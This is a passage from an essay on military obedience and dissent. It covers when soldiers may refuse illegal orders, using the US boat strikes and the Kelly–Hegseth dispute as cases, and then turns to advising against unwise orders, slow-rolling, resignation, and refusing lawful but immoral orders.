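Part of that gap is defensible. If lieutenants refused orders with a 10 per cent chance of being illegal, nine in ten of those refusals would be of lawful orders, and their army could not plan an attack. The harm of wrongful refusal should include the damage to trust as well as the lost mission. Lieutenants also have incomplete information and may overrate their own suspicions. But if these considerations triple *D* to 3, the threshold is still only 3/(3 + 9), or 0.25. It would reach 0.8 only if a wrongful refusal were four times as harmful as burning a village's food.

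A better argument for deference is that a soldier may be unable to judge whether an order is legal. The Law of War Manual, as reprinted by The Orders Project, limits the duty to refuse clearly illegal orders when the subordinate "is not competent to evaluate" whether anyone has broken the rule. A lieutenant can find out who eats from a grain store, but may not be able to judge whether a country is at war with a drug cartel.

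### The boat strikes

American forces have been killing people on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific since September 2025, alleging that they were smuggling drugs. A strike on 5 December 2026 killed two more, bringing the dead to at least 248 by the Associated Press's count, according to Inquisitr's *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026). A strike five days earlier had killed six and was the 73rd the military had disclosed and the first in more than a month, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). The news agency UPI's total was then three higher than the AP's.

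Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for the strikes, said "confirmed intelligence" showed that both boats were involved in trafficking. It called the six people killed in November "narco-terrorists" but did not name them, give their nationalities or say exactly where they died. The AP reports that the administration has offered little evidence for such claims.

The government's legal position is that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug-trafficking organisations it has designated as terrorist groups. This matters because in an armed conflict, a soldier may kill an enemy fighter who poses no threat at that moment. Outside armed conflict, the rules are closer to those for police, who may kill only to stop an imminent threat to life, and smuggling cocaine is not such a threat.

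In September 2026 Ben Saul, the United Nations special rapporteur on counterterrorism and human rights, found reasonable grounds to believe that the American strikes on drug boats were murders under international law, and said that the campaign could amount to crimes against humanity (Campbell 2026, *UN report says drug boat strikes are war crimes*). He also rejected an important part of the American case, that membership of a designated terrorist group is enough to give the United States a right to use force in self-defence. By then the campaign had killed 223 people in at least 68 strikes. A special rapporteur is an independent expert, so his findings do not bind a court-martial, but a soldier who takes them seriously can hardly put the chance that the strikes are illegal below 10 per cent.

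Wes Bryant, who directed air strikes for the Air Force and later ran the Pentagon's assessments of harm to civilians, told Campbell that intelligence staff, strike controllers, commanders and lawyers can all take part in a deliberate strike before anyone fires, and that any of them can say it is wrong. But what they know varies enormously, so some may be less able to judge for themselves whether a strike is legal. An analyst may have seen the evidence that a boat carries drugs, and a lawyer may have read the argument that there is an armed conflict. One Air Force special operations veteran said a door gunner may "know barely anything about what's going on" beyond the fact that the targets are some kind of traffickers.

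The steps therefore work differently at different points in the chain. An analyst who doubts the intelligence can ask for more, and a commander can ask counsel to explain the legal theory. A gunner who asks will probably be told that intelligence has confirmed the target and the lawyers have approved the strike. Asking is very useful when it settles the question, but the gunner cannot check either statement, so the answer would mostly provide reassurance.

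A gunner who refused would also have trouble at trial. A prosecutor could argue that whether an armed conflict with a cartel exists is a political question, like the legality of Michael New's deployment. The defence could answer that an order to kill specific people on a boat is an order to commit a specific crime, which military judges may not refuse to rule on by calling it political. Nobody can be confident which argument would win, so a gunner who refuses risks prison.

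The legality of one episode is much less in doubt. On 2 September 2025, in the first attack of the campaign, a strike left two survivors. News reports that November said a second strike killed them as they clung to the wreckage. The White House said that the admiral in command, Frank Bradley, ordered the second strike and acted lawfully. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected reports that he had told commanders to leave no one alive.

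The disagreement over whether there was an armed conflict hardly matters here. If there was none, killing the two survivors had no more justification than killing the others. If there was one, the law of war protected them as shipwrecked people, and the Law of War Manual gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as its first example of a clearly illegal order. A defender of the strike has to argue that the two men were still in the fight, for instance because they could have called other traffickers to collect them and the cargo. But nearly anyone in the water would call for help if they could, so that argument would remove protection from nearly all shipwrecked people. An article listed on Just Security's *Unlawful orders* page warns that American service members will suffer if killing defenceless survivors becomes acceptable.

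An operator watching live video of the wreck would have known most of what mattered without a theory of armed conflict or intelligence on the boat. That operator had a much stronger case for refusing than one ordered to fire the first missile, even though both orders came down the same chain of command on the same day.

### When the lawyers have already approved

Government lawyers have already given their opinion on whether a boat strike is legal before the order reaches an operator. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions for the executive branch, wrote a memo on the strikes. Just Security's page refers to debate over the memo before its release and to calls for more scrutiny of the military lawyers involved.

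The legal scholar Anthony Ghiotto argues that an official opinion of this kind makes an order look lawful in a way that subordinates can hardly see past. The opinion comes from people with more training and information than they have, so almost any doubt looks like amateur lawyering. It also strengthens the defence of obedience. The test of manifest illegality depends on what looks obvious, and an official opinion can make a grave illegality look debatable. If the government's own lawyers have called an act lawful, a court will struggle to find that a person of ordinary sense would have known it was unlawful.

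The obvious reply is that soldiers cannot each decide whether an order is legal. A strike involves many people, and if each of them reviewed the international law on armed conflict, they would disagree, some for bad reasons. Most have not seen the intelligence. It also seems unfair to punish a 22-year-old gunner for trusting an opinion that senior lawyers wrote. On this view, responsibility lies with those who wrote the opinion and those who gave the order.

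A lawyer's approval deserves more weight the more readily the lawyer would have rejected an unlawful order, which the officer cannot tell from the approval alone. Suppose, again for illustration, that an officer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an order is unlawful and asks a lawyer who approves 95 per cent of lawful orders and 10 per cent of unlawful ones. If the lawyer approves the order, the chance that it is unlawful falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.76), or about 2.6 per cent, and the officer should obey. If the lawyer is more compliant and approves 60 per cent of unlawful orders, but still 95 per cent of lawful ones, approval lowers the chance only to about 13.6 per cent, which is still above the 10 per cent threshold.

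The dismissal of senior judge advocates in 2025 matters even to soldiers who never meet one. In February, Hegseth removed the top judge advocates of the Army and the Air Force, and told reporters that he did not want lawyers to be roadblocks to the president's orders. Lawyers who have watched superiors lose their jobs have a reason to soften their objections, which gives soldiers who know this a reason to put less trust in a lawyer's approval. The dismissals don't show that the new top lawyers, or the thousands of judge advocates below them, approve things they believe to be unlawful.

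So the reply to Ghiotto only partly succeeds. It is convincing on the general question of whether the United States is at war with the cartels, which a gunner is in no position to answer. But Ghiotto is worried about what happens when the legal review higher up fails. The reply is also much weaker when a soldier can see the decisive facts, such as whether two people in the water have stopped fighting, because a memo about the whole campaign cannot establish those facts.

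### The 2025 video and what followed

Two months into the boat strikes, six members of Congress released "Don't Give Up the Ship", the video that began the public argument over illegal orders. According to the court opinion excerpted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the group acknowledged the "enormous stress and pressure" on service members and accused the administration of pitting the military against American citizens. Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, told viewers, "Our laws are clear. You can refuse illegal orders."

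This is correct as a statement of law, though too mild for manifestly unlawful orders, which soldiers must refuse. As advice, it leaves out the hard part, which is how a soldier can tell whether a particular order is illegal. Kelly's remark that the laws are clear holds for prisoners and shipwrecked survivors, but much less well for the rest of the boat campaign.

The Pentagon singled out Kelly because military retirees who draw a pension remain subject to military law. On 5 January 2026 Hegseth issued a letter of censure. As The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth* (2026) explains, the letter called for considering a reduction in Kelly's retired rank and pay and raised the possibility of criminal prosecution if he continued. Hegseth based the censure on the video and on other statements, including Kelly's criticism of the boat strikes and of the second strike on the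 survivors. Kelly sued a week later.

In February a Washington grand jury declined to indict the lawmakers, according to OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly's punishment* (2026). In Kelly's lawsuit, the government argued that members of the armed forces have weaker free-speech protection because the military depends on obedience and discipline. Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to extend that doctrine to the public remarks of a senator who had retired from the military (*Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth*, 2026). He barred the Pentagon from punishing Kelly while the case continues, and the Pentagon appealed.

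A federal appeals court heard the case on 7 May 2026. *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid to punish Mark Kelly* (Cole, 2026) reported that two of the three judges appeared ready to reject the Pentagon's position. Judge Nina Pillard observed that the Naval Academy at Annapolis teaches the video's message to all its students. The government's lawyer did not deny that soldiers may refuse illegal orders, but argued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*, that Kelly's later criticism of military decisions showed he was really counselling troops to disobey lawful ones. Both sides can therefore accept the rule and still disagree about which orders it covers.

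The dispute has since reached the House of Representatives, which voted 211 to 204 on 10 November 2026 to send articles of impeachment against Hegseth to the Judiciary Committee. Kime (2026), in *House Republicans sidestep effort to impeach Hegseth*, describes the vote as quashing the impeachment effort. According to Murray (2026), in *Hegseth ouster stalls, but Kelly feud goes on*, the allegations included retaliation against Kelly for protected speech. Democrats could bring the articles back when they take control of the House in January 2027.

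AlterNet's *Top Joint Chiefs lawyer gives guidance on how to respond* relays a December 2025 CNN report that the top lawyer for the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended that a commander who concludes an order is unlawful should ask to retire rather than resign in protest or provoke a dismissal. The concern was that a protest could look like a political act. But retirement is a form of exit, which the graded scheme reserves for lawful orders that an officer finds immoral, and it leaves the order in place. A retirement request also takes time to process, so if a strike is due that night, the commander still has to order it or refuse.

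## Unwise orders: advising against them and then obeying

A captain who is ordered to take a ridge at noon should give the colonel frank advice before the decision is final. If the colonel insists on noon, the captain should lead the attack with full effort, as if the plan were the captain's own.

General Matthew Ridgway, who commanded the United Nations forces in Korea and later became the Army's chief of staff, followed the same rule with civilians. *Matthew Ridgway and the Value of Persistent Dissent* (Crane, 2021) quotes his promise that civilian superiors could expect "fearless and forthright" opinions until they made a decision, and loyal execution of it afterwards.

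### Giving the advice

An officer should object before the superior decides, because other people start to rely on a decision as soon as they hear of it. Besides explaining the casualty estimate and proposing to attack at dusk, the captain should ask what the noon attack is for. If the colonel wants to hold the enemy in place, the captain may be able to suggest using mortar fire instead.

Feaver and Kohn, in their article reprinted by the National Defense University, give an example from higher in the chain of command. A civilian official might want to keep an aircraft carrier and its escorts off a foreign coast indefinitely to help the diplomats. Before deciding, the president needs to hear how hard the ships would be to supply and how the deployment would affect later naval operations.

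In *Dissent*, a 2022 lecture to Marine officers, Kohn calls speaking up an obligation. He says an officer who expects a decision to cause needless deaths and stays silent is guilty of "something of a dereliction". But he warns that an officer who objects to everything becomes a nag. George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff in the Second World War, let small disagreements with President Roosevelt pass so that Roosevelt would listen on the large ones.

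Kohn's other rule is to speak up but not out, which means taking objections to the boss and not to the press. Congress is a partial exception. A writer quoted in Strategic Insights' *Should General Dempsey Resign* points out that before the Senate confirms their promotions, generals and admirals promise under oath to give Congress candid advice. A senator who asks for a general's own opinion should therefore get it, even if the president has already decided.

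Feaver and Kohn think that an officer who keeps pressing the case beyond a certain point does harm, but they do not say exactly how to recognise that point. One workable test is whether the commander could explain the objection to somebody else. If the colonel could state the expected losses, the reason for them and the alternative, the captain has done what the duty requires, and repeating the argument would only add pressure. A captain who only hinted at a problem has not really given the advice. The captain should also call again if there are new facts, for example if the enemy reinforces the ridge at eleven.

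Ridgway thought an officer should put objections on important matters in writing and sign them. *The Discipline of Refusal* (Shulkitas, 2026) similarly proposes that, when a lawful action seems to threaten the constitutional order, an officer send a written concern to the commander and copy it to an inspector general. The commander would still decide whether to go ahead.

The duty to obey does not depend on whether the advising went well. Feaver and Kohn hold that officers must carry out a legal order even if nobody consulted them.

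### The right to be wrong

Under the 2022 open letter, civilians keep the right to be wrong even if others warned them that a policy was a mistake. The main argument for this right is accountability to voters, who can remove a president but not a general. If generals could block decisions they disliked, voters would be judging presidents for choices the generals had made.

Another argument for obeying is that civilian leaders know things that officers don't. Kohn believes even the most senior officers are almost always unaware of some of the national and international considerations behind a decision. For instance, a general who advises against sending troops to an ally may not know what the ally has offered in return.

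The argument from knowledge is the weaker of the two, because officers sometimes know better. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Mark Hertling, then a one-star general on the Joint Staff, concluded that the planned force could defeat the Iraqi army but could not stabilise a country of 25 million people. He recalls in The Bulwark's *Donald Trump, Gen. Kruse, and the Perils of Yes Men* that officers who raised this clashed with Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who believed a smaller, modernised force could achieve more. Hertling thinks the war showed that the officers were right. But if accountability is what matters, the decision still belonged to Rumsfeld and the president, and the officers were right to carry it out.

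Telling civilians to follow military advice would not help much, because officers disagree with each other. When President George W. Bush considered sending more troops to Iraq in 2006, some distinguished officers advised him to do it and others advised against it. He had to choose between them, and nobody in the military had a better claim to make that choice.

In return, civilians must listen closely to military advice, though they need not defer to it, according to Defense One's *Don't let the 'unequal dialogue' become a partisan one* (2025). They must also take responsibility for the result. Ridgway was especially critical of leaders who let the public think that their generals had agreed with them.

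The accountability argument needs some adjustment for the captain, since nobody elected the colonel. The colonel's authority is delegated from above, and a more senior officer can overrule or relieve the colonel. So the captain can appeal to the brigade commander, whereas a general who disagrees with the president has no higher commander to turn to.

### Orders that waste lives

The people who make decisions about a war are usually not the ones who die in it. Newbold, whom Strategic Insights also quotes, writes that misjudgments in war "are paid in blood" by the young, and thinks extreme circumstances may justify breaking with military tradition. Voters can punish a president at the next election, but that is too late for soldiers who have already died. James Dubik, a retired lieutenant general whose book NDU Press (2019) reviewed, argues that bad strategy and poor discussion between civilians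 and officers can prolong a war and waste lives. He thinks Feaver's theory gives too little weight to the moral side of such decisions.

Ridgway faced this problem in Italy in September 1943, as commander of the 82nd Airborne Division. His orders were to drop the division on Rome to support the landings at Salerno. Six German divisions were near the city, but the planners expected light opposition and counted on help from Italians who were about to change sides. General Harold Alexander, who commanded the army group, told Ridgway that ground forces would reach him within five days. Ridgway was sure they would arrive too late to save his men.

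While his troops went on preparing, Ridgway took his objections to Eisenhower's chief of staff and then to Alexander. Alexander would not cancel the drop, but he let Ridgway send officers secretly to Rome. Brigadier General Maxwell Taylor, who led them, was horrified by what he found and sent four messages in favour of cancelling, the last of them hours before take-off. Alexander then called off the operation, but Ridgway's headquarters did not acknowledge the message, so another general flew to the airfield, where 62 transports were already circling, and fired flares to stop the take-offs. He found Ridgway wearing a parachute and about to board.

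Ridgway later called it "inexcusable" for a commander to condone the unnecessary sacrifice of his men, yet he was ready to lead them into an operation he expected to destroy the division. The defence for going is that commanders at Salerno were expecting the drop, and a division commander can't know everything the army group knows. Ridgway was right about the danger, but an army that let officers refuse whenever they felt as sure as he did would also have to accept refusals from officers who were just as sure but mistaken.

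Colonel Leon Johnson was just as pessimistic about the 1943 raid on the oil refineries at Ploesti, in Romania. He expected the defenders to shoot his bombers to pieces and thought the raid would probably fail, as it did. He flew anyway and won the Medal of Honor. Kohn believes Johnson never objected, and treats this as an example of necessary silence, because an objection "might have unhinged his unit". That is a good reason not to object in front of the crews, but it does little to justify saying nothing in private to Colonel Jacob Smart, who had thought of the raid and had come to North Africa to persuade the crews to fly it.

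Both operations had a serious aim, so neither quite wasted lives for nothing. Suppose instead that a colonel orders an attack at half past ten on a ridge that the army will hand back after a ceasefire begins at eleven. If the captain asks why and the colonel has reason to think the enemy will break the ceasefire, the ridge may still matter and the usual case for obeying applies. If the colonel has no answer, that case is much weaker, because the colonel has no hidden information, no other unit is relying on the attack, and holding the colonel to account later cannot undo the deaths.

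The remaining worry is that officers would misuse an exception for pointless orders, and it is a real one, because soldiers under fire often cannot see the purpose of orders that have one. But refusing the exception for that reason means sending this company to die to preserve discipline in other cases, and I doubt many people would find that convincing if they were in the company. The captain's best course is to use the time left to appeal to the brigade commander. Ridgway appealed in this way when he objected to a proposed attack across the Volturno River, going to his corps commander and then to the army commander, who had it cancelled. An order this pointless may also stop being lawful at some stage.

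### When circumstances change

Some orders are sensible at first but become unwise later. Armies deal with this through mission command, which means telling subordinates the aim and letting them choose the method. The U.S. Army's *ADRP 6-0* (2012) traces the idea to the German practice of *Auftragstaktik*, under which officers and sergeants had a duty to do whatever they thought the situation required. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* uses the term "disciplined initiative" for acting inventively when existing orders no longer fit.

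Cohn and colleagues quote an example that General Mark Milley used to explain the idea when he was the Army's chief of staff. In it, he orders a young officer to seize Hill 101 to destroy the enemy, but the officer finds the enemy on Hill 102. Milley wanted the officer to go after the enemy on Hill 102.

An example shows the limits of this freedom. Suppose a major orders a lieutenant to hold a bridge until six o'clock so that a supply column can cross. At three, the column's commander radios that the column is crossing at a ford to the north instead, and that enemy troops are approaching the ford. If the lieutenant stays, the platoon will guard a bridge the column no longer needs while the enemy attacks the column.

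| Situation | What the lieutenant should do |
|---|---|
| Nothing has changed, but the lieutenant thinks the bridge was never worth holding | Tell the major, then hold the bridge |
| The column is at the ford, and the radio to the major works | Report the change, propose moving to the ford, and do what the major decides |
| The column is at the ford, and the lieutenant cannot reach the major | Move to the ford, and report the move as soon as possible |
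| The column is at the ford, the lieutenant cannot reach the major, and another company may need the bridge to retreat | Hold the bridge, or split the platoon if it is large enough |

The lieutenant may leave the bridge only because the facts have changed and the major does not know. If the major hears the news and still says to hold, the lieutenant must hold, because the order now takes the change into account. The last case is the hardest because the lieutenant knows why the major wanted the bridge for the column but may not know who else was counting on it. Commanders can prevent much of this trouble by explaining the purpose of an order when they give it.

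Commanders do not always welcome the initiative that doctrine encourages. General Townsend, in an article from Joint Base Langley-Eustis, admitted that many soldiers find mission command "confusing or insincere". A lieutenant who leaves the bridge may do what doctrine recommends and still have to answer to a major who wanted literal obedience.

Cohn and colleagues argue that this freedom does not extend to policy. A lieutenant near the bridge may know better than the major how to protect the column, but a general has no similar advantage in deciding what a war is for. If a president orders a limited war, a general who would prefer a larger one does not carry out the president's intent better by expanding it.

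### Vetoes, delay and silence

Officers can abuse the right to advise by leaving a superior with only one real choice. In 2009 President Obama wanted his commanders to develop a full counterterrorism option for Afghanistan. *Slow Rolls, Shoulder-Taps, and Coups* (Brooks and Pion-Berlin, 2022) reports that Admiral Mullen and Generals Petraeus and McChrystal resisted, and favoured a larger campaign against the insurgency. The officers may have been right about the strategy, but a president cannot properly reject an option that nobody has worked out. Feaver and Kohn think civilians are entitled to see a workable version of what they prefer, if only to learn how difficult it would be. For the same reason, Feaver and Kohn dislike the phrase "best military advice", which suggests that there is only one sound option. If the president turns that advice down and it leaks, critics can use it against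 the president.

An officer who has lost the argument can also deliberately obey slowly, which people in Washington call slow-rolling. Brooks and Pion-Berlin report that in 1999 the Joint Chiefs took weeks to send supplies to NATO to frustrate President Clinton's preference for ground operations against Serbia. During the Rwandan genocide in 1994, American military officials who had orders to provide equipment for a UN effort quibbled over the cost of transporting the vehicles and who would pay.

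Slow-rolling is disobedience, but it is much harder to detect than a refusal. A president who is refused openly can argue, replace the officer or reconsider, but one who hears "yes" and gets delay may conclude that the policy has failed when nobody has properly tried it. Kohn advises senior officers to warn civilians about a mistake and then "leave it at that", without slow-rolling.

Honest questions also take time, so delay alone is weak evidence of bad faith. It helps to ask whether the officer would have raised the same difficulty about an order he or she liked, and whether the superior knows how much time it is taking. The lieutenant who leaves the bridge passes this test by reporting the move and serving the major's aim, but the officials who argued about the vehicles for Rwanda probably fail it.

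Some people defend slow-rolling when the order is bad enough. When Ecuador's president ordered troops to restore order during mass protests in 2019, the soldiers guarded roads and commercial areas but left most of the repression to the police, and many people would be glad they did. But slow-rolling can obstruct a rescue mission just as effectively, and the public can't easily find out which kind of order the officers are obstructing.

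Officers may also withhold advice out of fear. The president has fired about 18 three- and four-star generals, according to one speaker in a Lawfare discussion. *Punishing Military Officers for Political Reasons Endangers Our Troops* (2025) warned that punishing Milley and firing Admiral Linda Fagan, the Coast Guard's commandant, could teach everyone in uniform that the administration would not tolerate disagreement. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, makes a similar complaint in PBS's *Hegseth has created climate of fear at Pentagon*.

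The warnings continued in 2026. In April, 72 retired generals, admirals and service secretaries filed a court brief supporting Senator Kelly. Protect Democracy's *72 retired generals, admirals, & service secretaries file amicus brief* (2026) describes the case as an attempt to punish Kelly's speech and intimidate other veterans. In October, *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* (Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2026) argued that leaders must be able to give candid advice and challenge questionable orders without fear of retaliation. A few days later, John Feeley, a former ambassador and Marine captain, asked in NSL4A's *General Officers and Speaking Truth to Power, In Search of Courage* (2026) why so few of more than 7,000 retired senior officers had publicly criticised Trump and Hegseth.

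This is good evidence that experienced people are worried, but it does not show how much advice serving officers now withhold, because withheld advice leaves no record. The silence Feeley describes is especially hard to interpret because, under Kohn's own guidelines, the most senior retired officers should not attack an administration they served while it is still in office. Civilians are also entitled to dismiss generals. The officers packed up their offices and left, which the Lawfare speaker took as a sign of healthy civilian control. Garret Exner argues in a Hudson Institute commentary that treating senior officers as beyond criticism itself damages civilian control.

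A president can dismiss a general for carrying out a decision badly without discouraging others from giving advice. Dismissing one for arguing against the decision will make the next general less likely to object. The president will still have the right to be wrong but will hear fewer warnings. Fear can also encourage slow-rolling, since an officer who cannot safely object in a meeting may agree there and delay the work afterwards.

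## Lawful orders one finds immoral: objecting, leaving or refusing

Suppose a lieutenant is lawfully ordered to clear families out of a block of flats and thinks the order is immoral. Official American guidance supports both obeying and refusing. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, conscience does not excuse disobeying a lawful order, but the Army doctrine that Maurer quoted in 2026 instructs soldiers to disobey "an unlawful or immoral order".

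### Which rule prevails

Wording like the doctrine's also appears in a line quoted in *Governing Military Norm-Defiance in a Norm-Defying Presidency* (Maurer, 2024): "Army forces reject and report illegal, unethical, or immoral orders or actions." The U.S. Army's leadership manual, *Army Leadership and the Profession* (2019), gives some support to both sides. It defines integrity as doing what is right, "legally and morally", which suggests that legality alone is not enough. But it also treats the oath to the Constitution as an obligation to follow the Uniform Code and "all applicable orders and directives".

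A court-martial would apply the Manual for Courts-Martial rather than Army doctrine. Doctrine describes how the Army wants its members to behave, but it cannot change what Congress and the president have made an offence. Maurer concludes that illegality is the only legal ground for disobeying an order. A soldier who refuses a lawful order because it is immoral has no legal defence, even if the refusal shows moral courage.

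In *United States v. Wilson*, the U.S. Court of Military Appeals cited Winthrop, the nineteenth-century authority on military law, who reported that religious scruples were "insufficient as a defence" to disobedience. It compared a soldier who develops such scruples with a civilian whose religion or conscience conflicts with the government's lawful orders.

The Manual's rule is about private convictions, but Army doctrine may use "immoral" to mean contrary to the professional ethic, the shared standards that bind officers as members of a profession. On that reading, which makes the two texts easier to reconcile, a soldier could not refuse an order because of his own religion but could refuse one that violated standards his fellow officers also accept. On Maurer's account of the law, this would not be a defence in court, but it still matters to an officer deciding whether to refuse and take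 the punishment.

### Objection, exit and refusal

The lieutenant has several options short of refusing. They are listed here roughly from the cheapest to the most costly.

| Response | Who can use it | Likely cost | What happens to the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object to the superior | Anyone | An annoyed superior, perhaps a worse evaluation | It stands unless the superior changes it |
| Ask to be excused | Anyone, but the superior may say no | Some loss of trust | Somebody else carries it out |
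| Retire | Mainly people with about 20 years' service | The rest of a career | It passes to a successor |
| Resign in protest | Officers, if the service accepts the resignation | The career, and for junior officers any pension | It passes to a successor, with publicity |
| Refuse openly | Anyone | Dismissal or a court-martial | Somebody else probably carries it out |

*Procedures for Ethical Dissent* (2005), a U.S. Army training circular, advises soldiers on how to object. They should first ask themselves how the Army's values and moral principles apply. They should then make sure the supervisor understands that helping to rethink a potentially unethical decision is the most loyal thing a subordinate can do. The lieutenant might tell the captain that it is wrong to put children out in January, and suggest using the school instead or giving the families a week to find somewhere to go.

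A moral objection disguised as a tactical one can be answered on tactical grounds alone. The disguise is tempting because captains are used to hearing tactical objections. If the lieutenant says only that the eviction will anger the town, the captain can answer by posting more guards, and the lieutenant will never have raised the objection about the children.

If the objection fails, the lieutenant can ask the captain to give the job to someone else. A sensible captain may well agree, since a reluctant officer is likely to do it badly. Reassigning the job spares the lieutenant's conscience, but it doesn't help the families unless the next lieutenant also objects.

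A lieutenant who is willing to fight, but not to evict these families, does not qualify for formal conscientious-objector status. *Conscientious Objection in the US Military* (2026) explains that the statute exempts people who oppose taking part in war because of "religious training and belief". The Supreme Court has interpreted this to include beliefs outside traditional religion that hold a place in a person's life "parallel to that filled by God", but the person must still oppose war in any form.

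Leaving the service is mostly open to senior people. Enlisted soldiers serve a fixed term and cannot simply resign, and a private who walks away commits a crime. Officers may offer to resign, but many owe years of service for their training, and a resignation takes effect only when the service accepts it. In *Breaking Ranks*, Milburn (2010), then a Marine lieutenant colonel, reminds senior officers that their subordinates can't resign to avoid going to war. He thinks a general should therefore use the privilege of resigning to achieve more than a clear conscience.

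Writers disagree about whether a general who resigns should say why publicly. Dubik, the retired general who criticised Feaver's theory for neglecting morality, wants resignation to be private and rare, mostly a response to wartime decisions that would waste lives. He thinks going public turns a matter of principle into a political one. *Frameworks for Dissent and Principled Resignation in the US Military* reports the objections that the press would almost certainly find out, and that a truly quiet resignation would not change the mind of a leader already set on the policy.

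A general who resigns only to avoid taking part in the policy can leave quietly, but one who resigns to stop it needs people to know why. That uses the military's prestige to put pressure on an elected government. Kohn objects to such pressure and considers even a hint of resigning in protest improper.

Any soldier can openly refuse an order they find immoral, but they risk prison if the order is lawful. During the Vietnam War, an Army doctor, Captain Howard Levy, refused to train Special Forces medics because he thought the training would put medicine to military use. A court-martial convicted him of wilfully disobeying a superior officer and sentenced him to three years in prison. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1974.

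The most senior officers may run the smallest legal risk. Maurer imagines the general in charge of American nuclear weapons refusing the president's lawful order to launch one. Article 90 would not apply, because it covers disobedience to a superior commissioned officer and the president is a civilian. The part of Article 92 on specific orders would not apply either, because it covers only orders given by members of the armed forces. A prosecutor would have to use a charge such as dereliction of duty and prove that obeying such an order was a customary duty with the force of law. Maurer thinks a conviction would be nearly impossible. The president could still dismiss the general and appoint someone willing to obey. Article 90 does apply to the lieutenant, whose order comes from a captain.

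### How often senior officers resign in protest

American generals and admirals almost never resign over a moral disagreement. *Exit as Voice*, a 2020 Strategy Bridge article by Yvonne Chiu of the Naval War College, found that no active-duty general or admiral had done so in the previous twenty years. Nobody resigned a commission even in the 1949 "Revolt of the Admirals", a bitter dispute over the cancellation of an aircraft carrier and the role of the new Air Force, though one Navy captain retired early.

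Chiu excludes early retirements from her count because they are hard to interpret. Lieutenant General Gregory Newbold retired in 2002, citing family reasons, and four years later said he regretted not having spoken publicly against invading Iraq. Major General John Batiste turned down a promotion in 2005 and asked to retire, giving his opposition to Rumsfeld and the Iraq policy as the reason. Admiral Alvin Holsey announced in October 2025, some weeks into the boat strikes, that he would leave Southern Command early. According to news reports, he had questioned the strikes, but he gave no public reason for leaving.

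Chiu thinks generals should resign more often, though still rarely. Her example is President Trump's intervention in several war-crimes cases in 2019. He pardoned three Army officers, two of them convicted of murder by courts-martial. He also stopped the Navy from taking SEAL status away from Edward Gallagher, who had posed for a photograph with a corpse. The president had the legal power to do all this. A SEAL admiral and the civilian secretary of the Navy reportedly threatened to resign, but neither did. Chiu thinks resigning would have been a fair sacrifice to expect from people who order others to risk their lives, and would have shown the soldiers who reported these crimes that someone senior was on their side.

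Support for resigning in protest is more common than actual resignations. The share of veterans who agreed that a senior officer should resign in protest when faced with an immoral order rose from 26 per cent in 1999 to 63 per cent in 2014. The long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which began between the two polls, could explain much of the change. *Frameworks for Dissent and Principled Resignation in the US Military* suggests that a new norm may be emerging, but calls for better studies of senior officers themselves. It is easier for veterans to endorse resignation than for a serving general to resign.

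A later survey did include officers who might become generals. Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation* reports the answers of 221 officers at three American war colleges between August 2020 and May 2021. They had about 20 years' service, and roughly three quarters were in the Army. Just over 87 per cent believed that a senior officer could sometimes disobey a lawful but "immoral or unwise" order from a civilian and still be loyal to a higher good. The officers then said how likely they would be to resign over several orders that the survey described as lawful.

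| Order from civilian leaders | Likely or very likely to resign |
|---|---|
| Use the military to support one faction during civil unrest | 55% |
| Target the families of suspected terrorists | 52% |
| Intern citizens who came from "high-threat countries" | 43% |
| Use interrogation methods that resemble torture | 39% |
| Fight an unnecessary war with unachievable aims | 36% |

These answers probably predict behaviour poorly. If they predicted it well, protest resignations would be fairly common among generals. Fewer than one in five of the students invited took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to respond. Saying in a survey that one would resign is also easier than giving up a career, and the scenarios are far more extreme than most situations generals face.

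Faced with an immoral order, about 53 per cent of the officers would rather resign quietly, and 35 per cent supported deliberately delaying its execution. Only about 15 per cent were inclined to disobey openly and then resign publicly or wait to be fired.

### The case against refusing, and the replies

Kohn objects that an officer who refuses a lawful order on moral grounds makes a decision that belongs to elected civilians. War on the Rocks quotes him as saying that the military has no autonomy "not derived from civilian political institutions". Kori Schake, a scholar of civil-military relations, likewise objects that refusal puts military judgment above elected government. On this view, the civilian right to be wrong covers immoral policies as well as foolish ones.

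Kohn also expects that if presidents come to fear that generals will refuse or resign, they will choose generals for loyalty and pliability and keep the rest out of important meetings. A norm meant to bring more conscience into decisions could then leave the president with officers who would not raise moral objections.

Milburn replies that a professional cannot hand over all moral judgment and remain a professional. He notes that officers swear to support the Constitution without promising to obey anyone, and that no service lists obedience as a core value. All 20 senior students he surveyed at the Marine Corps War College said they would disobey a lawful order in some circumstances. One would do so "when I cannot look at myself in the mirror afterwards", and another if the order would make the mission fail.

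That last answer shows a weakness in Milburn's position. He defines an immoral order as one that is likely to harm the nation, the military or subordinates and whose benefits do not clearly outweigh that harm. Nearly any bad plan fits this definition. The captain who thinks attacking the ridge at noon is a mistake could call the order immoral and refuse it.

Milburn's examples have a similar problem, because they give little support to refusing an order that is lawful and sensible but immoral. He thinks officers would have been justified in refusing to disband Iraq's security forces in 2003, a decision he suggests armed the insurgency. The policy was disastrous, but the main objection to it is that it was unwise. He also cites the treatment of detainees at Guantanamo Bay. The Supreme Court later held that the detainees were entitled to protection under the Geneva Conventions, so an officer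 who had refused to violate that protection would have been refusing an unlawful order.

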